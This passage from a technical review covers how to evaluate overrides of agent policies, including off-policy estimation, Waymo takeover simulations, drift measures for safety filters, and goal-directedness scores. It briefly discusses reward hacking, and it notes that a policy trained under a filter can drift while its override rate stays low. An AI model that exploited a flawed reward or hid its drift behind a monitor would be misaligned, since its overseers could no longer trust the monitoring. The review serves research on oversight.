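It is less clear how much of the poor performance comes from information that the failure score lacks. The standard failure-triggered program had a regret of 0.506, compared with 0.110 for a program that used the features of the run directly. When Zhang and colleagues instead chose the thresholds and order of actions that worked best on the test cases themselves, the failure score's regret fell to 0.275. Nobody could choose thresholds that way in practice, but the result suggests that up to 0.231 of the 0.396 gap was due to badly chosen thresholds. No two-threshold rule on that score could have removed the other 0.165.

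The advantage also depends on how good the intervention is. In ScienceWorld, where the intervention supplied three correct actions and then returned control, regret fell only from 0.245 to 0.169. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, the intervention asked the same model to redo its answer with a tool, and regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394. On the question-answering test HotpotQA, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. When the ALFWorld expert took only two or three steps before the run ended, programs that predicted a single quantity about the intervention did no better on average than those that predicted failure, and only the program that predicted both utilities still had an advantage.

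Zhang and colleagues then tested their program on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, with the larger model GPT-5.4 taking over instead of the expert planner. Their program handed over 35% of the tasks and succeeded on 45%, while the failure-triggered program handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. Handing over every task gave a 40% success rate. But the new program's average utility was only 0.020, and quitting after the first step would have scored −0.010. The researchers say they can't tell how much of the improvement came from better handovers and how much from quitting at better times.

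I think the data support the title, though the practical gain is large only if the intervention can rescue many failing runs and the failure score can't identify them. Running both branches to find out took about twice as long as running "continue" alone. In a separate test with four actions, running only a quarter of the extra branches, chosen where the program's predictions were least certain, kept 92% of the gain.

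### Reweighting the log

Without a simulator, the log may be the only data available. Off-policy evaluation estimates the return of one policy from runs that another policy produced. Here the runs come from the executed policy π̇, and the aim is to estimate J(π). *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes the standard methods.

Importance sampling gives each logged run a weight, which is the probability of its actions under the original policy divided by their probability under the executed policy:

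weight = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / π̇(aₜ | sₜ)

The symbol Π denotes the product of the ratios for all steps. The probability of a whole run also depends on how the world responds to each action, but those factors are the same under both policies and cancel. Multiplying each run's return by its weight and averaging over all runs therefore gives an unbiased estimate of J(π), provided the log covers everything the original policy might do.

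Suppose the operator tosses a coin at the junction and imposes the detour on heads. The robot would always choose its own route, so a run on that route has weight 1/0.5 = 2, and a detour run has weight 0. Half the runs contribute 2 × 6 = 12 and the rest contribute 0, so the average is 6, the correct J(π).

Multiplying more ratios together makes the estimate noisier. With ten such junctions in a row, only one run in 1,024 avoids every override, and it has a weight of 1,024. Jiang and Li note that the variance can easily grow exponentially with the length of the run. Weighting each reward only by the ratios up to that step reduces the noise, but estimates from long runs are still noisy.

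Suppose an overriding controller always forces the same three actions, each with probability 0.01 under the original policy. If the other steps are unchanged, the run's weight is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Collecting more runs won't help, because every run contains those three actions. The log covers one millionth of what the original agent would have done and has no examples of the rest. If any of the three actions had probability zero under π, the weight is zero and the log has no information about J(π).

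The missing requirement is overlap. In every state that the original policy can reach, any action it might take must also have some chance of being executed:

if π(a | s) > 0, then π̇(a | s) > 0

For long runs, many methods also require the two policies to visit mostly the same states. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (2024) finds that much of the earlier work makes some version of this stronger assumption.

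Safety filters usually violate overlap by design, because a filter that blocks every action it considers unsafe leaves no data on what would have followed those actions. Human operators cause a different problem because nobody knows the exact probability that they would step in. They may also react to something the log doesn't record, such as a pedestrian's expression.

Weighted importance sampling, a common variant, can hide the problem. It divides by the average weight, which usually makes the estimate more stable but slightly biased. If every run has a weight of one in a million, however, the division turns all the weights into 1. The estimate of J(π) is then the average return of the overridden runs, so the override appears not to have reduced the return. Evaluators can catch this by checking the average weight before dividing, since it should be close to 1 with full overlap.

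### Filling the gaps with a model

In a model-based estimate, the evaluator uses the log to learn how the world responds to actions and what rewards follow, then calculates what π would earn in that learned world. This avoids the weights and gives steadier estimates than importance sampling. It also gives estimates for actions that the log doesn't contain, but only by extrapolating. Jiang and Li warn that the resulting bias is generally hard to measure from the data.

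Their doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the log to correct it. If V̂ and Q̂ are the model's estimates of V_π and Q_π, rₜ is the reward at step t, and ρₜ is the importance ratio at that step alone, the estimate from step t onwards is

Vₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ (rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

The term in brackets is the model's error on what actually happened. In the coin-toss example, suppose the model predicts that the robot's own route returns 5 instead of 6. If the junction is the only choice, a run on that route gives an estimate of 5 + 2 × (6 − 5) = 7. A detour run has a ratio of 0, so its estimate stays at 5. The average is still 6, but the estimates are now 7 and 5 instead of 12 and 0, so we need far fewer runs.

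The name "doubly robust" refers to versions in which the evaluator must also estimate the importance ratios. The estimate is then right in the long run if either the ratios or the model is right. Overlap still matters because where the original agent's action never appears in the log, the log has no data to correct the model, and the estimate is only as good as the model.

### Simulating the moments after a takeover

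Self-driving cars have the same problem when a safety driver takes the wheel, because the log no longer shows what the car would have done. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo dealt with it. The data cover 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel, and 65,000 miles without one between January 2019 and September 2020.

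For each takeover, Schwall and colleagues started a simulation from the car's recorded position, speed and acceleration just before the operator stepped in. The driving software then received the recorded sensor data and chose its own actions for the next few seconds. They used the software version that had been in the car at the time, because a newer version already incorporated lessons from those takeovers and would not have been the original agent.

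The researchers next checked whether the simulated car overlapped with anyone else's recorded path. An overlap didn't necessarily mean a collision. In their example, the car slows for a pedestrian, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and keeps driving at the original speed. In the simulation, the car slows down and the recorded path of the vehicle behind goes straight through it, though a real driver would probably have braked.

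When Schwall and colleagues found an overlap, they replaced the other road user's recorded path with a model of how people avoid collisions. The model brakes or swerves after a reaction time, within human limits. They based it on data from real collisions and near-collisions, and it gives one fixed response to each situation.

More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no simulated contact. Most had nothing to do with safety, so this doesn't mean that the operators were bad at spotting danger. The published total is 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated, but Schwall and colleagues counted as simulated two contacts that happened on the road after an operator had taken over. There were therefore 20 contacts on the road and 27 that happened only in simulation. The simulation indicated that the two reclassified contacts would have been moderately worse without the takeover, so the override seems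 to have reduced the harm in both cases without preventing it.

Five of the eight most serious events, in which an airbag deployed or would have been expected to, were simulated. In one, a car was driving the wrong way down the road at night. The simulated Waymo car stopped in its lane, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The researchers assumed that the other driver was impaired or exhausted and wouldn't swerve. If they had assumed an alert driver, they might not have counted a collision.

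Waymo has since used these simulations in other ways. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how staff review simulated takeovers to find new situations for a test library, and rerun old driving logs with new software. Waymo (2026) has announced a simulator that uses a learned model to generate camera and lidar (laser-ranging) data. It can be used to check whether a car that yielded could safely have driven more confidently. Reconstructing a scene from recorded images works poorly if the simulated car strays far from the original route, because the sensors recorded nothing from those positions. A learned model can fill in the missing views. Waymo says that the results stay realistic, but a realistic scene may still differ from what the car would have encountered.

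Waymo also reports much more driving with nobody at the wheel to take over, 271.3 million miles through June 2026, and uses it to check its safety record in retrospect. These miles show directly how often the current system has collisions when driving on its own, but they can't show what would have happened in any particular takeover in 2019.

### When other people react

Some simulations change one car's actions and keep all other road users' behaviour fixed. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) describes a test that runs the same scene in CARLA with one car acting differently while everything else replays identically. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) likewise has the other vehicle follow a predetermined path. This isolates the effect of the car's actions, but only shows what would have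 happened if no one else had reacted to them.

If other agents can react, the answer depends on how the model makes them behave. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) duplicated a simulated road at one instant and made the leading car brake in the copy. The default model of the following driver keeps such a large gap that there were no collisions, so an evaluator who used it would conclude that an override to prevent a rear-end collision was never necessary. The paper instead varied the drivers from timid to aggressive over 4,200 braking tests and reported how close the cars came, rather than relying on the number of crashes.

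In the real world, nobody can restore the state and try again. If the delivery robot takes the detour and the vase survives, no amount of data will show whether that particular vase would have broken. The evaluator can still learn that the robot's own route breaks it in one run out of five. A company can use a randomised trial to estimate such averages where mistakes do little harm, as with late parcels, but not when a car is about to hit someone. Whenever the operator wants to impose the detour, a coin flip determines whether it goes ahead. The comparison then covers the situations in which the operator would intervene, includes real people's reactions, and restores overlap.

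When a trial is too dangerous, the evaluator has to state what other people might have done. Suppose a colleague is walking towards the junction when the operator imposes the detour, which returns 4. The robot's own route would have returned 6 if the colleague had stepped aside, but only 3 if the colleague had blocked the corridor for 3 steps. The override therefore lowered the return by 2 in the first case and raised it by 1 in the second. Schwall and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to such responses instead of picking one. If each response is equally likely, the expected loss is 0.5, but the evaluator can only justify those odds by watching how people behave around the robot.

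## How far has the behaviour moved, and does that distance matter?

Measuring reward loss requires a reward and an estimate of what would have happened without the override. Behavioural drift, the distance between what the original policy would do and what the system executes, is often much easier to measure, and researchers have long used it as a stand-in for faithfulness. *Planning to please* (1993) describes a supervisor on Earth giving orders to a vehicle on Mars. The vehicle has to use its judgement because it has information the supervisor lacks, and the paper's solutions compare candidate plans by the distance between them. But a vehicle that leaves its route to avoid a crevasse may end up as far from the plan as one that gets lost.

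### Counting and sizing the changes

The override rate requires only a log of the proposed and executed actions. For a run of T steps,

override rate = (number of steps where executed action ≠ proposed action) / T

Each override of the delivery robot changes one action, so the override rate is 1/6 for the detour and 1/4 for both the diversion and the wide swing. The detour reduces reward by 2, the diversion by 10 and the wide swing by 0. The detour has the lowest rate only because it makes the run longer. After the diversion, the robot is in a room from which it can't deliver, but the log records its steps there as undisturbed because it chooses them itself.

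If actions are numbers, the evaluator can also measure the size of the correction:

average correction = (1/T) Σ |executed action − proposed action|

When a filter reduces a drone's 40-degree turn to 25 degrees, the correction at that step is 15 degrees. The size of the correction distinguishes a filter that changes actions slightly from one that changes them drastically. Like action projection, this measure requires a sensible definition of distance between actions. If an action combines a force with a turning rate, someone has to decide what change in force counts as equal to a given change in turning rate.

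For systems that hand over control for long stretches, a simpler measure is the share of steps that each controller executes:

share of controller k = (number of steps with controller k in charge) / T

This requires only a record of who was in charge. As in the chess study, the overriding controller's share can exceed the override rate.

### Comparing probabilities

When policies choose at random, an evaluator can compare their probabilities directly. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the total variation distance, which in state s is

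D_TV(s) = ½ Σₐ |π̇(a | s) − π(a | s)|

The distance runs from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies that never choose the same action. In the earlier example, forbidding "right" changed the robot's action probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.625, 0.375 and 0, so the distance is ½ × (0.125 + 0.075 + 0.2) = 0.2.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence weights each action by how often the executed policy takes it:

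D_KL(s) = Σₐ π̇(a | s) ln(π̇(a | s) / π(a | s))

Here the KL divergence is ln 1.25, or about 0.22. Swapping π and π̇ would make it infinite, because the original policy sometimes goes right and the filtered one never does. Achiam and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality, D_TV ≤ √(D_KL/2), to bound the total variation distance using the KL divergence.

Both measures require the action probabilities of the two policies, which are often available for a neural network but not for a human operator. When they are unavailable, the override rate can partly substitute for them. In any state, the chance that the executed action differs from the proposed one is at least D_TV, so the long-run override rate is an upper limit on the average D_TV in the states visited. The override rate can be far higher than that average. If an agent picks left or right with equal probability and an override swaps every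 choice, the override rate is 100% and D_TV is 0.

### Why a small change in actions can lead somewhere else

None of these measures shows where the agent ends up. For that, an evaluator can compare how much time the agent spends in each state with and without the override. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, define the discounted state distribution as

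d_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The state-action distribution ρ_π(s, a) is defined the same way for state-action pairs. The total variation distance between two such distributions is again half the sum of the absolute differences. Measuring it takes effort because it requires runs, or good estimates of runs, both with and without the override.

A lemma in *Absolute Policy Optimization* (2023) limits how far the state distribution can move. Halving both sides to turn it into a total variation distance gives

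D_TV(d_π̇, d_π) ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × average D_TV of the actions

With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 99. An early change can alter every later state, and the multiplier reflects that.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it takes along an endless corridor, and at each step an override has a 1% chance of pushing it into a pit. The action drift is 0.01 in every corridor state. But with γ = 0.99, the agent spends about half its discounted time in the pit, so the state drift is about 0.5.

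*Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes a simulated system for controlling patients' glucose, in which policies with similar action probabilities produced very different glucose levels. The paper also compared ways to prevent a newly trained policy from exploiting a flawed reward. Limiting the new policy's state-action distance from a trusted policy consistently worked better than limiting its action distance.

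Applying these measures to the delivery robot requires a few more details about the building. Suppose the junction is the second square on the robot's route. The detour and the diversion share no later squares with that route except the destination, and the wide swing rejoins it for the last step. To compare runs of equal length, let a robot that finishes early stand still without reward until step 6. If the state is the robot's square, the distances are:

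| Override | Override rate | State distance | State-action distance | Reward loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detour | 1/6 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 2 |
| Diversion | 1/4 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 10 |
| Wide swing | 1/4 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0 |

The detour and the diversion are equally far from the robot's own behaviour. One delivers the parcel late and the other never delivers it.

### What a small distance guarantees

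A small state-action distance does limit the reward loss. The expected return is an average of rewards over the state-action distribution, scaled by the length of the run:

J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ ρ_π(s, a) R(s, a)

Let D be the total variation distance between ρ_π and ρ_π̇. The override reduces the agent's share of time in some state-action pairs by D in total and increases it in others by the same amount. At worst, all the lost time earned the highest reward, r_max, and all the new time earns the lowest, r_min. Therefore

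reward loss ≤ D × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves this for rewards between 0 and r_max. In the corridor, D is about 0.5 and the rewards run from 0 to 1, so the bound is about 50, which is also the actual loss.

For runs of fixed length, the number of steps replaces 1/(1 − γ). The delivery robot earns at most 9 in a step (the delivery minus the step cost) and at least −1. The bound is therefore 6 × 0.83 × 10 = 50 for the detour and the diversion, and 20 for the wide swing. The true losses are well below these bounds.

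The guarantee is much weaker when only the action drift is known. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* combines the two steps, from actions to states and from states to reward, into a bound that simplifies to

reward loss ≤ average D_TV of the actions × r_max / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, an action drift of 0.01 allows a loss of 100, which is everything the agent could earn, while a state-action distance of 0.01 allows a loss of only 1. Xu and colleagues, who studied programs that imitate an expert, use a three-state example to show that the squared term is unavoidable in the worst case. Achiam and colleagues proved a related bound to keep a robot's training safe, but at discount factors close to 1 its penalty for drift was so large that training might advance only in small steps. They capped the average KL divergence at each update instead.

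A large change in behaviour does not guarantee any loss of return. If an operator sends the delivery robot down a parallel corridor of the same length from its first square, every step before arrival can be different and the loss is still 0. If every action earned the same reward, two policies could never choose the same action and still have the same return.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested whether distance can at least tell a wanted change from an unwanted one. In each of four small grid environments, the researchers trained a safe starting policy, a policy that exploited a flaw in the observed reward, and a policy trained on the true reward. They scored each as

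observed return − λ × distance from the safe policy

and looked for any positive weight λ that would put the policy trained on the true reward first. In many cases there was none. To see why, suppose the safe policy has an observed return of 1, the good policy 3 and the exploiting policy 5. If the good policy is 0.2 away from the safe one and the exploiting policy 0.8, any λ between 3.3 and 10 works. If both are 0.8 away, the penalty is the same for both and the exploiting policy always wins. A limit on distance therefore helps only when bad changes take the agent farther than good ones, which seems to have been true more often in the environments of *Correlated Proxies*.

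### A filter that overrode nearly everything

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) measured override rates in simulated delivery drones. About 65 aircraft flew crossing and merging routes in each run, and a neural network controlled their speeds to keep them apart. The network had learned from accurate satellite positions, but at test time Zongo and Wei falsified the positions and speeds to make other aircraft seem less dangerous than they were.

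A safety filter calculated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the false data. If the network's choice (slow down, hold speed or accelerate) failed a safety condition in that situation, the filter substituted the nearest choice that passed. When the filter assumed the largest possible error, its override rate approached 100% at low levels of falsification. With more moderate assumptions, the rate was relatively low. In both cases, the number of near-collisions (two aircraft within 100 metres of each other) was statistically indistinguishable from the number without a filter. Zongo and Wei attribute this to the filter looking only one second ahead, which broke up the multi-step manoeuvres the network had learned.

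Another version fed the worst-case situation to the network and left its actions alone. Near-collisions fell from an average of 0.24 to 0.02 per run, although with accurate positions they rose from 0.02 to 0.08. The override rate in this version is zero by definition, because the aircraft always did what the network chose, yet the average minimum separation grew from 250 to 375 metres. To detect such a change in behaviour, an evaluator has to run the network on the original input as well and compare the two actions.

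The filter in this experiment was hand-designed, and the network had never trained with it. Zongo and Wei note that filters trained together with the policy have done better elsewhere, and that filtering actions can offer a formal guarantee that filtering inputs lacks.

### The same rate for good and bad reasons

A high override rate can indicate that the filter and the agent are no longer well matched. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, using a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal past ten obstacles. The filter, called a shield, replaced each unsafe command with the nearest safe one. The researchers trained five controllers with the shield in place, then changed the vehicle's mass, braking force and acceleration, and ran each controller 100 times in every configuration.

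Stolz and colleagues' intervention rate is the override rate in the states the shielded vehicle visits. It rose when the vehicle was lighter or could accelerate harder, but the reward and the share of runs that reached the goal stayed similar or improved. When the brakes were weaker, a shield with outdated settings allowed collisions. Correcting the settings eliminated the collisions and made the shield intervene more often. The higher rate did not indicate a fault in either case. Stolz and colleagues found the median reward a more informative warning sign in most configurations, though they recommend combining it with task-specific measures because an agent can exploit its reward.

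### Drift from an unaided pilot

Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, measure drift from a person's behaviour rather than from a program's. In their simulation, a mathematical model of a pilot controls the pitch of an F-16 while an automatic assistant adds its own command. They define workload as the square of the pilot's command plus the square of its rate of change. They also simulate the same pilot and aircraft without assistance, and a filter limits the assistant so that the assisted flight stays close to this baseline.

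The separate baseline matters because an earlier method without one kept accepting a slowly growing fault in the assistant. That method calculated the acceptable range of workload from the assisted flight itself, so the range moved along with the fault.

The researchers tested a working assistant and four faults. Some of their results are below, including the typical (root mean square) difference in workload from the unaided pilot. A negative change in tracking error means the aircraft followed its target better than with the pilot alone.

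| Assistant | Workload difference | Change in tracking error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working, no filter | 0.0294 | −30.2% |
| Stuck at one command, no filter | 0.0244 | +7.5% |
| Working, filtered | 0.0131 | −12.9% |
| Reversed, filtered | 0.0137 | +11.1% |
| Amplified 35 times, filtered | 0.0136 | −13.3% |

Without the filter, the working assistant moved the pilot's workload farther from normal than the stuck one did. With the filter, three quite different assistants produced almost the same drift, and one of them made tracking worse. Limiting drift did contain the faults, including that of the amplified assistant, which raised the tracking error by 76.7% without the filter. But the limit also removed more than half of the working assistant's benefit. Real pilots may adapt to an assistant in ways that this simple model doesn't.

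### Sharing the steps between two controllers

In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested a setup in which the language model GPT-6 Astra could hand control of a simulated robot to a specially trained policy for up to 300 steps at a time and then take it back. EBench has 26 household, shop and factory tasks. The trained policy can count as the original agent and the language model as the overriding controller.

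In separate experiments, two trained policies executed an average of 66.9% and 65.4% of the steps. The share of steps a policy executed on a task did not correlate significantly with how often it succeeded at that task on its own (r = 0.31 and 0.23). On seven tasks where one of the policies succeeded at most 10% of the time, the language model still let it execute 60% of the steps.

Results on two tasks show that the share of steps a policy executes is a poor guide to the outcome. Working alone, the policy InternW0-Δ succeeded in 60% of attempts both at putting glasses into a case and at a task called Shop. With the language model involved, the policy executed 85% of the steps on the glasses task and 83% on Shop, but its success rate rose to 80% on the glasses task and fell to 5% on Shop. Shop allows 5,000 steps, and the policy needed at least 4,161 of them when it succeeded alone, so there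 was little time to recover from a dropped object. Each task had only 20 attempts, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

### Monitoring without a reward

Drift measures are most useful as an alarm, because an operator can calculate an override rate while the robots are working, without knowing their reward or simulating what they would have done alone. If a delivery fleet's rate jumps from 2% to 10% overnight, something has changed, perhaps a sensor, the filter's settings or the layout of a building. The operator can then estimate the reward loss on a sample of the affected runs.

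The robot benchmark suggests that control shares can serve the same purpose. The trained policies executed 58–64% of the steps in the final tenth of successful runs, but only 35–36% in unsuccessful ones. The language model tended to step in to handle slips and lost objects, so a fall in the policies' share may be a sign of earlier trouble and doesn't show that the takeover caused the failure.

A low override rate is harder to interpret, because a single changed action can strand the delivery robot. The rate can also fall towards zero if the agent keeps training with a filter in place and learns to propose only what the filter allows, however far its policy has moved from the original. Running a frozen copy of the original policy on the same observations would reveal that movement. Goal drift in language-model agents, where the agent itself gradually stops pursuing its objective, requires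 different tests.

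## Can the original objective still be recognised in the overridden behaviour?

Distances between policies don't reflect the purpose of the behaviour, so they can't distinguish a system that is pursuing its original objective by a different route from one that has been redirected to another objective. Another way to measure whether the original objective survives is to test how well it still predicts what the system does.

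### Predicting behaviour from a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) built such a test in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves left or right. Finding the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.

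The calculation starts with a family of policies that pursue the cheese with every possible level of competence. For each expected reward that some policy can reach, the family contains the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. This way, the family assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and its skill. For a single decision, these policies have the form

π_β(a | s) = exp(β R(s, a)) / Σ exp(β R(s, a′))

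where the sum runs over all available actions a′. The number β sets the competence. At β = 0 the mouse picks a side at random, at very large β it always finds the cheese, and at negative β it tends to avoid it. In longer tasks, a long-run value of each action replaces R(s, a).

Next, the evaluator finds the member of the family that best predicts the observed moves. For the 80% mouse, that is the policy that also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, which has β = ln 2. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random would score ln ½ = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. In general, with n actions available at each step,

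MEG_R(π) = max_β E_π[Σ (ln π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/n))]

A perfect mouse scores ln 2, or 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as evidence that the mouse wants the cheese, because its move is twice as likely if it does as if it moves at random. The score can't fall below 0 or exceed the sum of ln n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. Ten such moves could therefore score up to 6.9, so scores from tasks with different numbers of decisions are not directly comparable.

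Multiplying the reward by a constant or adding a bonus leaves the score unchanged. If the designers double the value of cheese, the best-fitting β halves and the predictions stay the same. If β were fixed at 1, the perfect mouse would seem to pursue the doubled reward more strongly, because the average log-probability of its moves would rise from −0.13 to −0.018.

### A mouse whose moves are reversed

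Now suppose that a controller overrides a perfect mouse by reversing its move with probability α. The executed policy goes towards the cheese with probability 1 − α, and so does the policy that predicts it best. The score is

MEG_R(π̇) = ln 2 − H(α), where H(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α)

H(α) is the entropy of the reversals, a measure of their unpredictability. The expected reward is 1 − 2α.

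| Chance of reversal, α | Expected reward | MEG | Signed MEG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The score drops much faster than the reward at first. When one move in five is reversed, the mouse keeps 60% of its reward advantage over a random mouse but only 28% of its score.

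Complete reversal gets the same MEG score as perfect preservation, because the position of the cheese predicts the behaviour of a mouse that always avoids it just as well as that of a mouse that always finds it. To address this, MacDermott and colleagues offer a variant in a footnote that multiplies MEG by the sign of J(π) − J(random). The last column shows this signed version for the executed policy. The signed version is better for studying overrides, since a hostile controller may well try to make the agent do the opposite of its job.

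### Scoring both policies

The executed policy's score has to be compared with the original policy's score to show what the override did. If the executed policy scores 0.19 and the original mouse was perfect, the override lowered the score by 0.50. If the original mouse went towards the cheese only 60% of the time, the override raised the score from 0.02 to 0.19 and made the behaviour fit the objective better. If the score goes from positive to negative, the override turned the behaviour against the objective.

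A high executed score also doesn't show which controller is pursuing the goal. If a helper replaces every move of a randomly wandering mouse with a step towards the cheese, the executed policy scores 0.69 and the original scores 0. Policies with equal scores can still behave differently in ways that R doesn't record. The delivery robot's wide swing would score about the same as its own route, because both return 6.

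MacDermott and colleagues tested what amounts to a random override. In CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid, an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. The researchers replaced a share ε of an optimal agent's choices with random ones, and the score fell towards 0 as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.9. In a second experiment, they kept the agent optimal and enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score fell again, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. An evaluator should therefore score both policies with the same reward and in the same environment.

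A single override can lower the score by moving the agent to a place where its actions no longer matter. For example, if a robot is diverted into a room where every action has the same return, its steps there add nothing to the score, even if it spends them all trying to get out. To separate the effect of the new location from a change in behaviour, an evaluator can also score the original policy from the states that follow the override.

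### Incompetence and false beliefs

A low score for the original agent may mean that it lacks the goal or the skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve by using its capabilities fully. An agent scores 1 if it uses them fully, 0 if it performs at random, and below 0 if it does worse than random. An agent that measures blocks badly won't build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has. If a filter forbids right turns, evaluators should measure the agent's capabilities with the filter on, or they will mistake the filter's effect for a lack of effort.

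An agent may also pursue its goal competently while acting on a false belief. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, which had to walk to a goal through grids written as text. The model made optimal moves 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. The researchers then trained a classifier to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map.

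Some of those matches may be coincidences. On an open grid, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so even a random move has a good chance of being optimal on the wrong map. The share of matches was 88.4% on the most open grids where the model made any mistakes, and 37.4% in mazes. Editing the model's internal activity also had little reliable effect on its moves, so it isn't clear that the model was using the map the classifier found.

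The same experiments show why a baseline without overrides matters. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model still collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistakes were moves towards the key. An evaluator who saw only overridden runs might attribute this behaviour to the override.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because behavioural scores depend on how the evaluator formalises goals and agents, and internal probes depend on how the evaluator interprets internal states. This matters less when comparing two policies under one stated objective, because both scores depend on the same assumptions. However, a different choice of variables could still change the size of the difference.

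### Inferring an unknown objective

When the agent's reward is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG over a whole class of possible rewards. The result depends heavily on which rewards the class includes. If it includes rewards for the actions themselves, every policy that always picks the same action in a given state gets the maximum score, even a controller that only steers left. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human overrides, adds that a high score shows only that the behaviour fits some objective, not that the agent has that objective.

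Inverse reinforcement learning tries to identify an agent's objective by extracting a reward function from observed optimal behaviour (Ng and Russell, 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*). Ng and Russell found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The most extreme is a reward of 0 for everything, which makes every policy optimal.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward leave behaviour the same. One is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds its discounted change to the reward:

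R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, suppose the delivery robot gets an extra point for every square it moves closer to its destination and loses one for every square it moves away. If it starts four squares away, every route that reaches the destination earns exactly 4 extra points in total, so the extra points don't change how the robot ranks those routes.

Another change moves reward between the possible results of an action without altering the average. Suppose a robot has a 0.2 probability of breaking a vase when it goes past, and loses 15 points if the vase breaks. It loses 3 points on average, so it will behave exactly like a robot that loses 3 points each time it goes past, whether or not the vase breaks.

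An optimal agent also reveals little about places it never visits. The robot's usual behaviour shows that the dead-end room isn't worth entering, but not whether the room is worth −4 or −400. An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more if the observer knows how its errors arise. If it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, the observer can work out from their frequencies how much worse each option is. Skalse and colleagues show that with unlimited data from such an agent, only potential shaping, the averaging of results, and rewards in unreachable places remain uncertain.

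### What the detoured robot seems to want

Suppose an observer sees the delivery robot take the detour every time and doesn't know that an operator is imposing it. If the robot lost w points for each broken vase, its own route would return 6 − 0.2w, compared with 4 for the detour. The detour would then be better whenever w is more than 10, so the observer could easily conclude that the robot's objective penalises broken vases.

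The observer could equally conclude that the robot dislikes going past the vase. A penalty of 15 for breaking the vase or 3 for going past it would reduce the return from the robot's own route to 3, so the detour is best either way. If someone glued the vase down, a robot that disliked breaking it would go back to its own route, while one that disliked going past it would keep taking the detour. The real robot would keep taking the detour for as long as the operator made it do so.

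Skalse and colleagues prove that ambiguity about which reward explains an agent's behaviour can make an inferred reward useless in a new environment. If actions have different effects there, the old behaviour may put no limit on their average reward. From the original agent's side, an override also changes what actions do, because the robot proposes "straight on" but turns. A reward inferred from its proposals under the override may therefore be wrong once the override ends.

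The uncertainty is even greater if the observer doesn't know how well the agent plans. The detoured robot might want a quick delivery but be bad at finding routes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour if the observer assumes nothing about how the agent plans. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because reversing both the reward and the planning gives an almost equally simple explanation of the same behaviour. For example, the fully reversed mouse may want to avoid cheese and plan well, or it may want cheese and always choose the worst move.

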